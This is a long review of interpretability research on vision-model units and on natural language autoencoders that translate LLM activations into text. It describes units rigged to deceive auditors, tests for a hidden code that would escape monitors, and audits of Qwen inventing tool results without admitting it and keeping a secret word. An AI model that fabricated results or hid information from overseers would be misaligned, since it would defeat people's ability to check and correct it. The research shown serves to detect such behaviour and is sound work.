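Larger models might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so they may not need to use one unit for several unrelated things. Models trained on more images also make decisions that are more like people's, which is another reason to expect scale to help. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by applying the choice test to 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The models had between 7 and 89 million parameters and had learned from between 1 million and 400 million images.

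They found that scale did not improve interpretability. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for most models, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both.

A harder version of the test, used for two of the models, replaced the photographs that had the most extreme activations with less extreme ones. The stronger of the two photographs being compared was at about the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the references stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

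This is a serious limitation, because the 99th percentile is still very high. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate a unit at least that strongly, and the references show only the top nine. The harder test would be unfair if the less extreme photographs showed something different, but Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. A smooth distribution doesn't guarantee a single meaning, though, and La Rosa and colleagues found different labels for weaker and stronger activations of the same unit. If that is common, the top nine images are a poor guide to the rest of a unit's range, even when people understand those images well.

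### What the choice test measures

People can also pass the choice test by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, the other photograph must be the answer. A participant can work this out without knowing what activates the unit.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model that divides the picture into patches. The original scores were 83 and 80 percent, which made the ResNet seem easier to interpret.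 Measured from the new baselines, however, the ResNet's score rose by 23 points and the transformer's by about 26, which reverses the order.

Resemblance may be enough to pass the test, too. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For a test photograph q, the program calculates

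Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references.

If q⁺ is the strongly activating test photograph and q⁻ the other one, the estimated chance of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly a difference in similarity leads to a confident choice. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs. The researchers set α using people's results for 5 percent of the units in the 2023 study.

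Across all the units in that study, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because each unit had only about 30 human responses, even a perfect method would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to predict which units in two models would be easiest and hardest, and tested those units with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better than average on the easy units and worse than average on the hard ones.

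An earlier attempt by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a simpler measure of similarity and matched human results well only in a network's early layers. The newer program may do better because its similarity measure was trained on human judgements. Automatic scores don't always match human results. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared ways of selecting the most important pixels of a face for recognising its expression. The choice of method clearly affected how well people recognised the expression but had less effect on a classifier.

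Without having to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units from 835 models. They estimate that testing people on this scale would cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet again had the highest score, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). When the researchers followed one network during training, its score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined. They suspect that networks first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

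The program predicts how well people will do on the test without using a hypothesis about what a unit detects. A high score therefore means that a unit's top images look alike and differ from its bottom images. The invented bar unit would probably get a mediocre score because fences, barcodes and radiators don't look much alike overall, even though six or seven words describe exactly what it detects.

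### How synthetic images can mislead

Synthetic images helped in the original choice test, but they can also completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its synthetic image.

Geirhos and colleagues built a new unit from GoogLeNet's existing units for feathers and doughnuts and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. If the input is a photograph, the new unit copies the feather unit. Otherwise it copies the doughnut unit. The procedure that makes a synthetic image starts from random noise, and the image doesn't look like a photograph at any step, so the new unit copies the doughnut unit throughout. They did the same for every unit in the last layer, and could make the units' synthetic images show arbitrary pictures,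 including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the trick adds a component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same synthetic image, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this is realistic. They mainly wanted to show that a unit's synthetic image and its behaviour on photographs can be unrelated.

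They then looked for a similar problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet. A synthetic image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

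Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural images. This may be too strong, because they tested only units in the output layer, and people in the earlier experiments did learn something about inner units from synthetic images. A synthetic image can show some of what activates a unit even if the network processes it differently from natural images. Their practical advice is more moderate, treating synthetic images as suitable for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

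They also prove that no improvement to the optimisation can solve the problem in general. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest possible activations and the images that produce them. If they guess the midpoint of the two values for every other image, their error is at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units could share the same perfect image of dark vertical bars, while one responds strongly to radiators and the other doesn't respond to them. A reader who sees only that image can't tell which unit it belongs to. A smaller error can be guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

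However, this result covers the worst case across all possible images and networks, and real networks may be much more predictable. The same logic applies to photographs, since knowing a unit's response to nine of them doesn't determine its response to a tenth. Photographs at least come from the kind of input that people usually want to understand, but Geirhos and colleagues note that others have found ways to manipulate explanations that use photographs too.

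### More realistic synthetic images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for real images, instead of making the unit's activation as high as possible. For an output unit, the real images are photographs of its class, and for an inner unit they are the patches that activate it most. The method penalises repeating a pattern all over the picture, as older methods often do, because this produces too many high values. For inner units, it also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass in the background of many bird photographs doesn't end up in the image for a beak.

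Image models recognise VITAL's images much more often than those made by MACO, a leading earlier method. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 67 percent of VITAL's images, 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to do three tasks:

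- For output units, they saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image reflected it.
- For inner units, they rated how well a synthetic image matched real patches that strongly activate the unit.
- In the last task they saw only a synthetic image of a class and had to put it into words. A program then measured how similar their words were to the hidden class name.

VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the others. At the 5th percentile, similarity was almost 0.5 for VITAL and about 0.25 for the others. VITAL also did best in a separate multiple-choice test.

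The third task is the most convincing because participants had no hint of the answer. But it used only output units, whose meanings are already known and mostly have common names. For inner units, participants rated resemblance to patches that the method had used as references, which partly explains any good ratings. These comparisons were also only between synthetic images, so they don't show whether VITAL's images would help people predict activations as well as plain photographs do. Copying the statistics of real photographs could even bring back some of the coincidences that synthetic images were meant to avoid. Weighting by relevance should reduce this problem, but only if the relevance estimates are right.

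### How photographs can mislead

Real examples can suggest different meanings for a neuron depending on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model using sentences instead of photographs. They chose a neuron in the last layer and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences from one dataset seemed to have a clear common meaning, but with other datasets the same neuron seemed to mean something else. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any text collection covers only a small part of the possible English sentences. They recommend using several datasets.

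The bar unit could easily cause the same illusion. Its top nine images might all be fences in a collection of street scenes, and all barcodes in a collection of groceries. Each set would look coherent but suggest a different wrong answer, and someone who saw both would be much closer to the right one. Ramaswamy and colleagues' results with two image collections suggest that real image models have this problem too.

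The choice test is unlikely to reveal the illusion because Borowski and colleagues took both the references and the test photographs from ImageNet. If a collection contains fences but no barcodes, someone who believes the bar unit detects fences will get every answer right. Testing people on photographs from a different collection would be a simple improvement.

People's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether their descriptions are right, either. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features from six models and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68. But different people's descriptions agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other model, and they matched the images second worst. For some individual features, people were very sure of a wrong description.

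### Recognising a concept without naming it

Examples would have a clear advantage over words if people could recognise some concepts that they could not describe. Borowski and colleagues found hints of this. They were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. Four participants said that their first gut feeling about synthetic images was more reliable than further thought. But a program can predict people's success from visual similarity alone, so participants may have matched the general look of the images without recognising any particular concept.

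Colin and colleagues tested recognition and description separately, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, people saw one synthetic image and nine photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature is active. In one experiment, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they wrote a short description. Neither task lets people answer by ruling out a wrong option.

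A click scores 100 at the most active point, 50 at a point with average activation and 0 at the least active point. The median score was 86 for a standard classifier and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size. CLIP then compared each description with the most active parts of the nine photographs. The standard classifier again did best of the five, though the differences were small. It scored 0.273 and the others scored 0.253 to 0.266, while descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19.

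Across the six models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84. Models with features people could locate also tended to have features people could describe, which is evidence against a large class of features that are easy to recognise but hard to put into words. Both scores were higher for models whose features are active in small, well-defined areas. But six models is a small sample, and an average can hide exceptions. Colin and colleagues show individual features that people could locate but not describe well, and others for which the reverse was true. Some of the poor descriptions may be good ones that CLIP failed to match with the images.

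*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a better idea of what such features look like. The researchers annotated about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of three vision transformers. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated how interpretable a sample of features and ordinary neurons were. Both groups found features easier to interpret than neurons in all layers. (Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in an exploratory comparison with their automatic score, which may be because that score measures only visual similarity.)

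Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late ones. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. The researchers eventually described them in ordinary words, but it took a lot of effort.

Another feature shows what words can add to examples. It responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within one of the square patches the model divides the picture into. Someone who saw only the top images would notice the corners but have no reason to think about the patches, whereas a single sentence explains the restriction.

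Research on human communication suggests that an unnameable concept can become nameable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes an experiment in which two people repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figures. At first, one figure was "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". After several rounds, it was "the ice skater". The pair could use this short name because they had both seen the figure, and it would mean little to someone who had not. Examples can therefore prepare people for a new word.

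Xie and Alanwar report that researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, and that people wrongly assumed others shared their own meaning. Two readers of the same description may therefore expect a unit to respond to somewhat different images, whereas seeing the same photographs at least gives them the same starting point.

Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In the best-known case, people who describe a face are worse at recognising it later. Xie and Alanwar report that the effect has been replicated, but its size depends on when people give the description. This may be because a description preserves what is easy to say, such as hair colour, and draws attention away from the overall arrangement of the face.

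It isn't clear how far this applies to explanations of neural networks. Faces are unusual because people distinguish them very well but have few words for the differences. A feature for a particular texture may be similar, but one for school buses isn't. People in the face experiments also wrote their own descriptions, which is different from reading someone else's. The effect could still matter for experiments like that of Chiaburu and colleagues, in which people described a feature in words before predicting where it would be active. Writing the description may have helped them by making them think carefully, or it may have made them ignore details they had noticed but not written down. Comparing them with a second group that made predictions without writing anything would show whether writing helped or hurt.

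### Comparing text, attributes and examples directly

None of these studies showed the same people text, attributes and example images for the same units. Ramaswamy and colleagues came closest by comparing attributes with example images. But they showed the two formats to different people, didn't include free-text descriptions, and asked about a network's final prediction rather than what activates a unit.

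Combining results from separate experiments doesn't provide a reliable comparison of words and pictures. The same kind of reference photographs led to 92 percent correct answers in the choice test and 67 percent in the test with covered squares. An effect of the task this large could easily hide any difference between words and pictures. Also, people interpret example images themselves, while a text description already contains someone else's conclusion about the examples, so a bad result could be due to the person or model that wrote the description and not to the use of words.

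A fair experiment would therefore need good descriptions, written by people who had seen a unit's responses to many images and not just the top nine. Each participant would see several formats, with different units in each, and every unit would appear in every format across participants. The test photographs would cover the whole range of activations, and some would come from a collection that wasn't used to make the explanations. A group given uninformative explanations would show how well people can do by guessing. For the bar unit, such an experiment could show whether people who read "thin dark vertical bars on a pale background" predict its response to a row of birches better than people who have seen images of fences, radiators and barcodes.

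## Rebuilding activations from text

A description can predict when one feature is active and still leave out most of what the layer encodes. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes a whole activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The error shows how much information the text has lost. Esser and colleagues' invertible translator lost no information, but people had to supply the names, whereas an NLA uses ordinary English from the start and loses some information.

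Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The researchers trained NLAs for three Claude models and released other NLAs for openly available models.

### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, the language model whose activations the NLA explains. The first half, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the token embedding at one marked position in this prompt with the activation *h*, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then continues the prompt as usual, producing an explanation *z* of four or five short passages.

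The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. Its input is *z* inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor receives neither *h* nor the original text, so any information in ĥ about this particular activation must come from *z*.

Unmodified copies don't work. The verbalizer has never encountered a deep-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each truncated text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. For the summaries, the researchers asked Opus what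 a model would need to be thinking about to predict the next words, which Opus had to guess from the text without seeing the activation. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

In the second phase, which uses reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. Each receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², so explanations that lead to smaller errors become more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to produce *h* from *z* through ordinary training steps. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer's word choices helps to keep the text readable, but nothing in this phase checks whether the explanations are true.

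The usual measure of success is variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation and E stands for the average over many activations. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and reconstructions at 0.15 from the originals. Variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length 1, so the measure concerns only their direction.

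The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The measure gives most weight to whatever makes activations differ most from one another, which may not be what a reader cares about, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70 percent of the concepts in the activation. The value is also less impressive given that Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached 0.64 on a small Qwen model with a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any explanation. A verbalizer could therefore score well by quoting recent words, which would tell a reader nothing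 new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found verbatim quotations in their explanations, though these didn't dominate.

### Tests for a private code

The reward would be just as high if the text passed between the two halves were in a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while variance explained kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished NLAs hid information in particular word choices or in the order of passages. They paraphrased each explanation, shuffled its passages or translated it into French, keeping the meaning the same, and passed the result to the reconstructor. If the information were hidden in these ways, reconstruction should collapse. Variance explained fell only slightly, and the gap between original and altered explanations did not widen during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing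 the explanation to two or three sentences lowered variance explained much more, but those changes also remove content, so the larger drops are poor evidence of a hidden code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï measured damage as the distance a change moved the reconstruction, divided by the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median paraphrase caused damage of 0.021, while shuffling the individual words caused 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that any private conventions mostly concern word order. However, shuffling the words of an ordinary English sentence also destroys much of its meaning, so a private convention isn't needed to explain this result. One in twenty paraphrases caused damage of more than 0.25, and nothing in the wording showed which ones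 would.

These tests suggest that the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A false statement also has an ordinary meaning, though.

### Informative text with false claims

NLAs often confabulate. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation correctly identified the subject but also referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a work that the text had not named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split explanations into separate claims and check them against the source text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore recommend reading for recurring themes and distrusting individual details.

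They hoped the reconstructor could help identify false claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one related to the text increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. These differences appeared on average but were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though training might be expected to eliminate them if they contribute less to the reconstruction.

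*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) measured the usefulness and truth of explanations separately for four of the released NLAs. One judge, a language model, saw only an explanation and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, its language or whether it contained a certain name. It answered 79 to 86 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the NLA, and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. A second judge checked every claim the explanations made about the source against the source itself, and found 76 to 93 percent of them unsupported or contradicted.

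A mostly wrong explanation can still be informative if its errors are close to the truth. One source sentence gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The explanation instead gave three incompatible names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader can still tell from them that the sentence reveals someone's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell". Errors like these may well bring the reconstruction closer to the activation than the accurate but vague phrase "a person's name" would.

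Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models to observe how these properties change during training. The explanations became more specific. The researchers paired sources that share a topic but differ in detail, as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" do, and asked the judge a question whose answer differed between them. With no explanation, the judge performed at chance. With the right explanation, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 after the warm start and 0.68 to 0.82 later in training. By then, the other source's explanation also misled the judge more strongly, as one would expect if the text had become more specific.

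Confabulation grew over the same period. Lek and colleagues combined the share of bad claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with variance explained during training. That doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate instead, but they studied larger models with a different judge, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

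Most of the problem was present before reinforcement learning began. In the new runs, the share of bad claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points on average and ended near 80 percent. The warm start is a likely cause, because the summaries contain details from the source that the activation may not retain, so a verbalizer that has to imitate them learns to guess.

### What a single guess cannot reward

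Lek and colleagues identify a weakness in the standard reward, which scores one reconstruction against one activation. They illustrate it with an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). An explanation that amounts to "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four directions.

The reward doesn't reflect this. Without the explanation, the mean of the four possibilities is (0, 0), and every guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2. With the explanation, guessing "right" gives an error of 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, which again averages 2. Guessing "up" gives an error of 2 in both cases. No guess does better, so "horizontal" gets no more reward than an empty explanation. In general, the best achievable expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations that remain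 possible given the explanation. Information that leaves the mean unchanged therefore doesn't increase the reward.

The solution is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate turns it into (0.55, 0.50). Given only this copy, "right" has a probability of about 51 percent and "up" about 44 percent. The best estimate lies between them, at roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal", which didn't help when the reconstructor had only the text, now rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" to about 95 percent. The best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), with a squared error of less than 0.01.

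Flow-NLA, the method Lek and colleagues built on this idea, trains a reconstructor to remove noise from activations with the help of the explanation. The noisy copy is x = a·h + b·ε, where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. (The method also rescales *h* first.) The reconstructor estimates the noise as ε̂, and the verbalizer's reward is

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8.

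At the lower end of this range, the copy is almost pure noise, so the task is close to the original single guess. At the upper end, the copy is almost clean and reveals the activation regardless of the text. Neither extreme is informative on its own, and for Qwen, about 96 percent of the variation in reward between competing explanations came from the middle half of the range. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, R is a lower bound on the log-probability the reconstructor assigns to the activation given the text. With ideal reconstructors, "horizontal" earns about log 2 more than an uninformative explanation because it halves the possibilities.

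The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method, using the runs by Lek and colleagues.

| Target model | Method | Classification questions correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
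| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA keeps the explanations about as useful for classification and reduces the share of bad claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, but most claims are still bad. It mainly prevents that share from rising during reinforcement learning and does little about the errors left from the warm start. Its explanations were slightly worse at helping a judge predict whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

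The four-direction example also doesn't show why confabulation should fall. It shows that some information doesn't affect the standard reward, whereas a confabulated name adds unwarranted detail. Lek and colleagues concede that their reward could still favour unsupported claims, because it too is computed without comparing the text with the source. Besides changing the reward, they scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one, which may account for some of the improvement.

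### Identifying a state and describing it

Checking an explanation's claims against the source tests only what the explanation implies about the input. People also want to know what the model is doing with that input, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction provides no evidence about this.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that makes two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description may be accurate enough to single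 out the suspect even if the witness has no idea what that person did.

They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. It deleted only claims about the input, so it didn't test any claim about the model's processing. If the reconstruction score measured truth, a false claim should affect it equally whether or not the claim is related to the text. But related false claims help more than unrelated ones, which suggests that the score measures how close the wording comes to the right region.

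Denamganaï proves a version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer in any NLA swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. Every reconstruction and every score based on it stays the same, but a person who reads the text now mistakes rabbits for mice and mice for rabbits. The same holds for any reversible relabelling of explanations, so no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the text is true when read as ordinary English.

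In practice, the warm start and the penalty on unusual wording make such a swap unlikely, and the paraphrase tests are evidence against it. But an NLA's text can also be misleading without any code. Denamganaï reports an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible explanations. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, and only 7.6 percent of the normal NLA's.

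Still, identifying a state and describing its role are not always separate. Suppose the model has just read "rabbit" in one case and plans to end the next line with "rabbit" in another. If the two activations differ, a reconstructor can learn the difference, and an explanation that confuses reading with planning will lead to a worse reconstruction. The score fails to distinguish a true account from a false one only when both point to the same activation. Šekrst and Geld accept that a claim about the model's processing can affect the reconstruction, as it does when researchers edit an NLA's text to change a model's behaviour. They reply that in such cases the behaviour confirms the claim, while the score measures only how far the vector moved. That seems right, but their example is invented, and they don't measure how often a false account of a state's role scores as well as a true one.

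Denamganaï measured something close to this for claims about the input. Qwen processed 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, then changed claims in them to make false versions, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Each true account had up to eight false versions with one claim changed and up to eight with two changed. A judge had to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the judge's result with an explanation from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect result.

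| What the judge reads | Finding the right conversation | Finding the true account among altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| The conversation itself (Qwen's set) | 95% | 99.7% |

The explanations help recognise a conversation but are poor for checking its details. Some of those details may be missing from the activation, since it comes from a single token near the end. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained directly on the activation, scored 17 percent, little better than the text. This part of the result therefore can't show how much was lost in translating the activation into words.

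A second experiment comes closer to Šekrst and Geld's concern because it concerns the cause of an answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and only a run without the hint can tell them apart. A linear probe on the activation ranked a random case where the hint changed the answer above a random case where it didn't about 72 percent of the time, so here the activation did contain some of the relevant information. That figure is slightly inflated because Denamganaï had chosen the best of nine token positions. But none of the 465 explanations from that position mentioned a hint, and readers of the text closed at most 8 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result,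 so little of the information reached the text.

Šekrst and Geld want NLA reports to list claims that identify a state separately from claims about what the state does. They would treat the second kind as hypotheses until they pass a test on the model's behaviour, at least where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also want reports to include how often the checkable claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat explanations as hypotheses that need independent confirmation, but Šekrst and Geld object that this is hardest to get where people most want an NLA's help, such as when a model may be hiding its goals.

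### Two readers of the same activation

If an activation had one natural description in English, different methods should produce similar descriptions. Denamganaï compared Gemma's NLA with an Activation Oracle, a version of the same model trained to answer questions about activations. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, not on reconstruction. Denamganaï gave the oracle the same activations as the NLA and the prompt "Describe this text."

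A language model split both texts into concepts and checked which ones the other text supported. It found no support in the NLA's explanation for 71 percent of the oracle's concepts, and no support in the oracle's answer for 84 percent of the NLA's. The second figure is higher partly because the NLA wrote more, about 12 concepts per activation to the oracle's 4. The two texts still overlapped more than texts about different conversations.

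Both texts can be right even when they overlap little, just as two people can accurately describe the same photograph as "a beach in the evening" and "mostly orange and blue". In the first examples that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. This difference fits their training, since the warm start teaches an NLA to write whatever helps to predict the next words. The oracle was also at a disadvantage because the activations came from a layer it wasn't trained on and the request was not one of its usual questions. Its own answers overlapped about as little when it read two different layers of the same model. A concept's absence from one reader's text is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

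### Testing NLAs on what auditors want to know

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) built tests around questions that someone investigating a model might ask. They trained their NLAs on Qwen3-8B.

The first group of tests concerns latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't state. Qwen had to infer the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English, once from the document and once from NLA explanations of a few activations recorded while it processed the document. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. This is good evidence that NLA text can contain true information that is not obvious to the model from the document. It doesn't refute Šekrst and Geld, because a writer's native language is a fact about the input, not about what an internal state does. The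 advantage may also disappear with stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone.

The second test also uses hints. Qwen was given 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered wrongly, a run without the mark showed whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then estimated whether it had, using the explanation of the activation at the last square. Scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving. This looks more encouraging than Denamganaï's result, but the judge was also given 48 other explanations labelled with the correct verdict. It could have learned which kinds of text tend to accompany a misled answer even if no explanation described the mark's influence correctly. The test therefore shows that the explanations carry some information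 about the cause, but not that a person could read the cause from them.

For the third test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". For transcripts without any invention, such phrases appeared only about 1 percent of the time. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare versions of the method.

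The fabrication test also showed that one description can cover several tokens. Explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and explained the average. Signs of fabrication became more frequent as they averaged more tokens, until the average included tokens outside the invented passage. Averaging had the opposite effect in a test on versions of Qwen trained to keep a secret word. The word mostly appeared in explanations of the first token of the reply, so averaging that token with its neighbours diluted the signal.

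### Fewer false claims, and skills that decline

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. A judge checked each explanation against the source and against several continuations sampled from the model. Applying this throughout training made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the text vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA invented a student organisation at Berkeley and a club at Loyola. The NLA trained with the judge produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be false but would fit many other texts.

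Applying the same supervision only for 50 rounds after the normal 500 worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the text became only slightly vaguer. The only clear loss was in sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Unlike Flow-NLA, this approach directly rewards agreement with the source. But the judge can only check claims about the text, so claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized and remain as unreliable as before.

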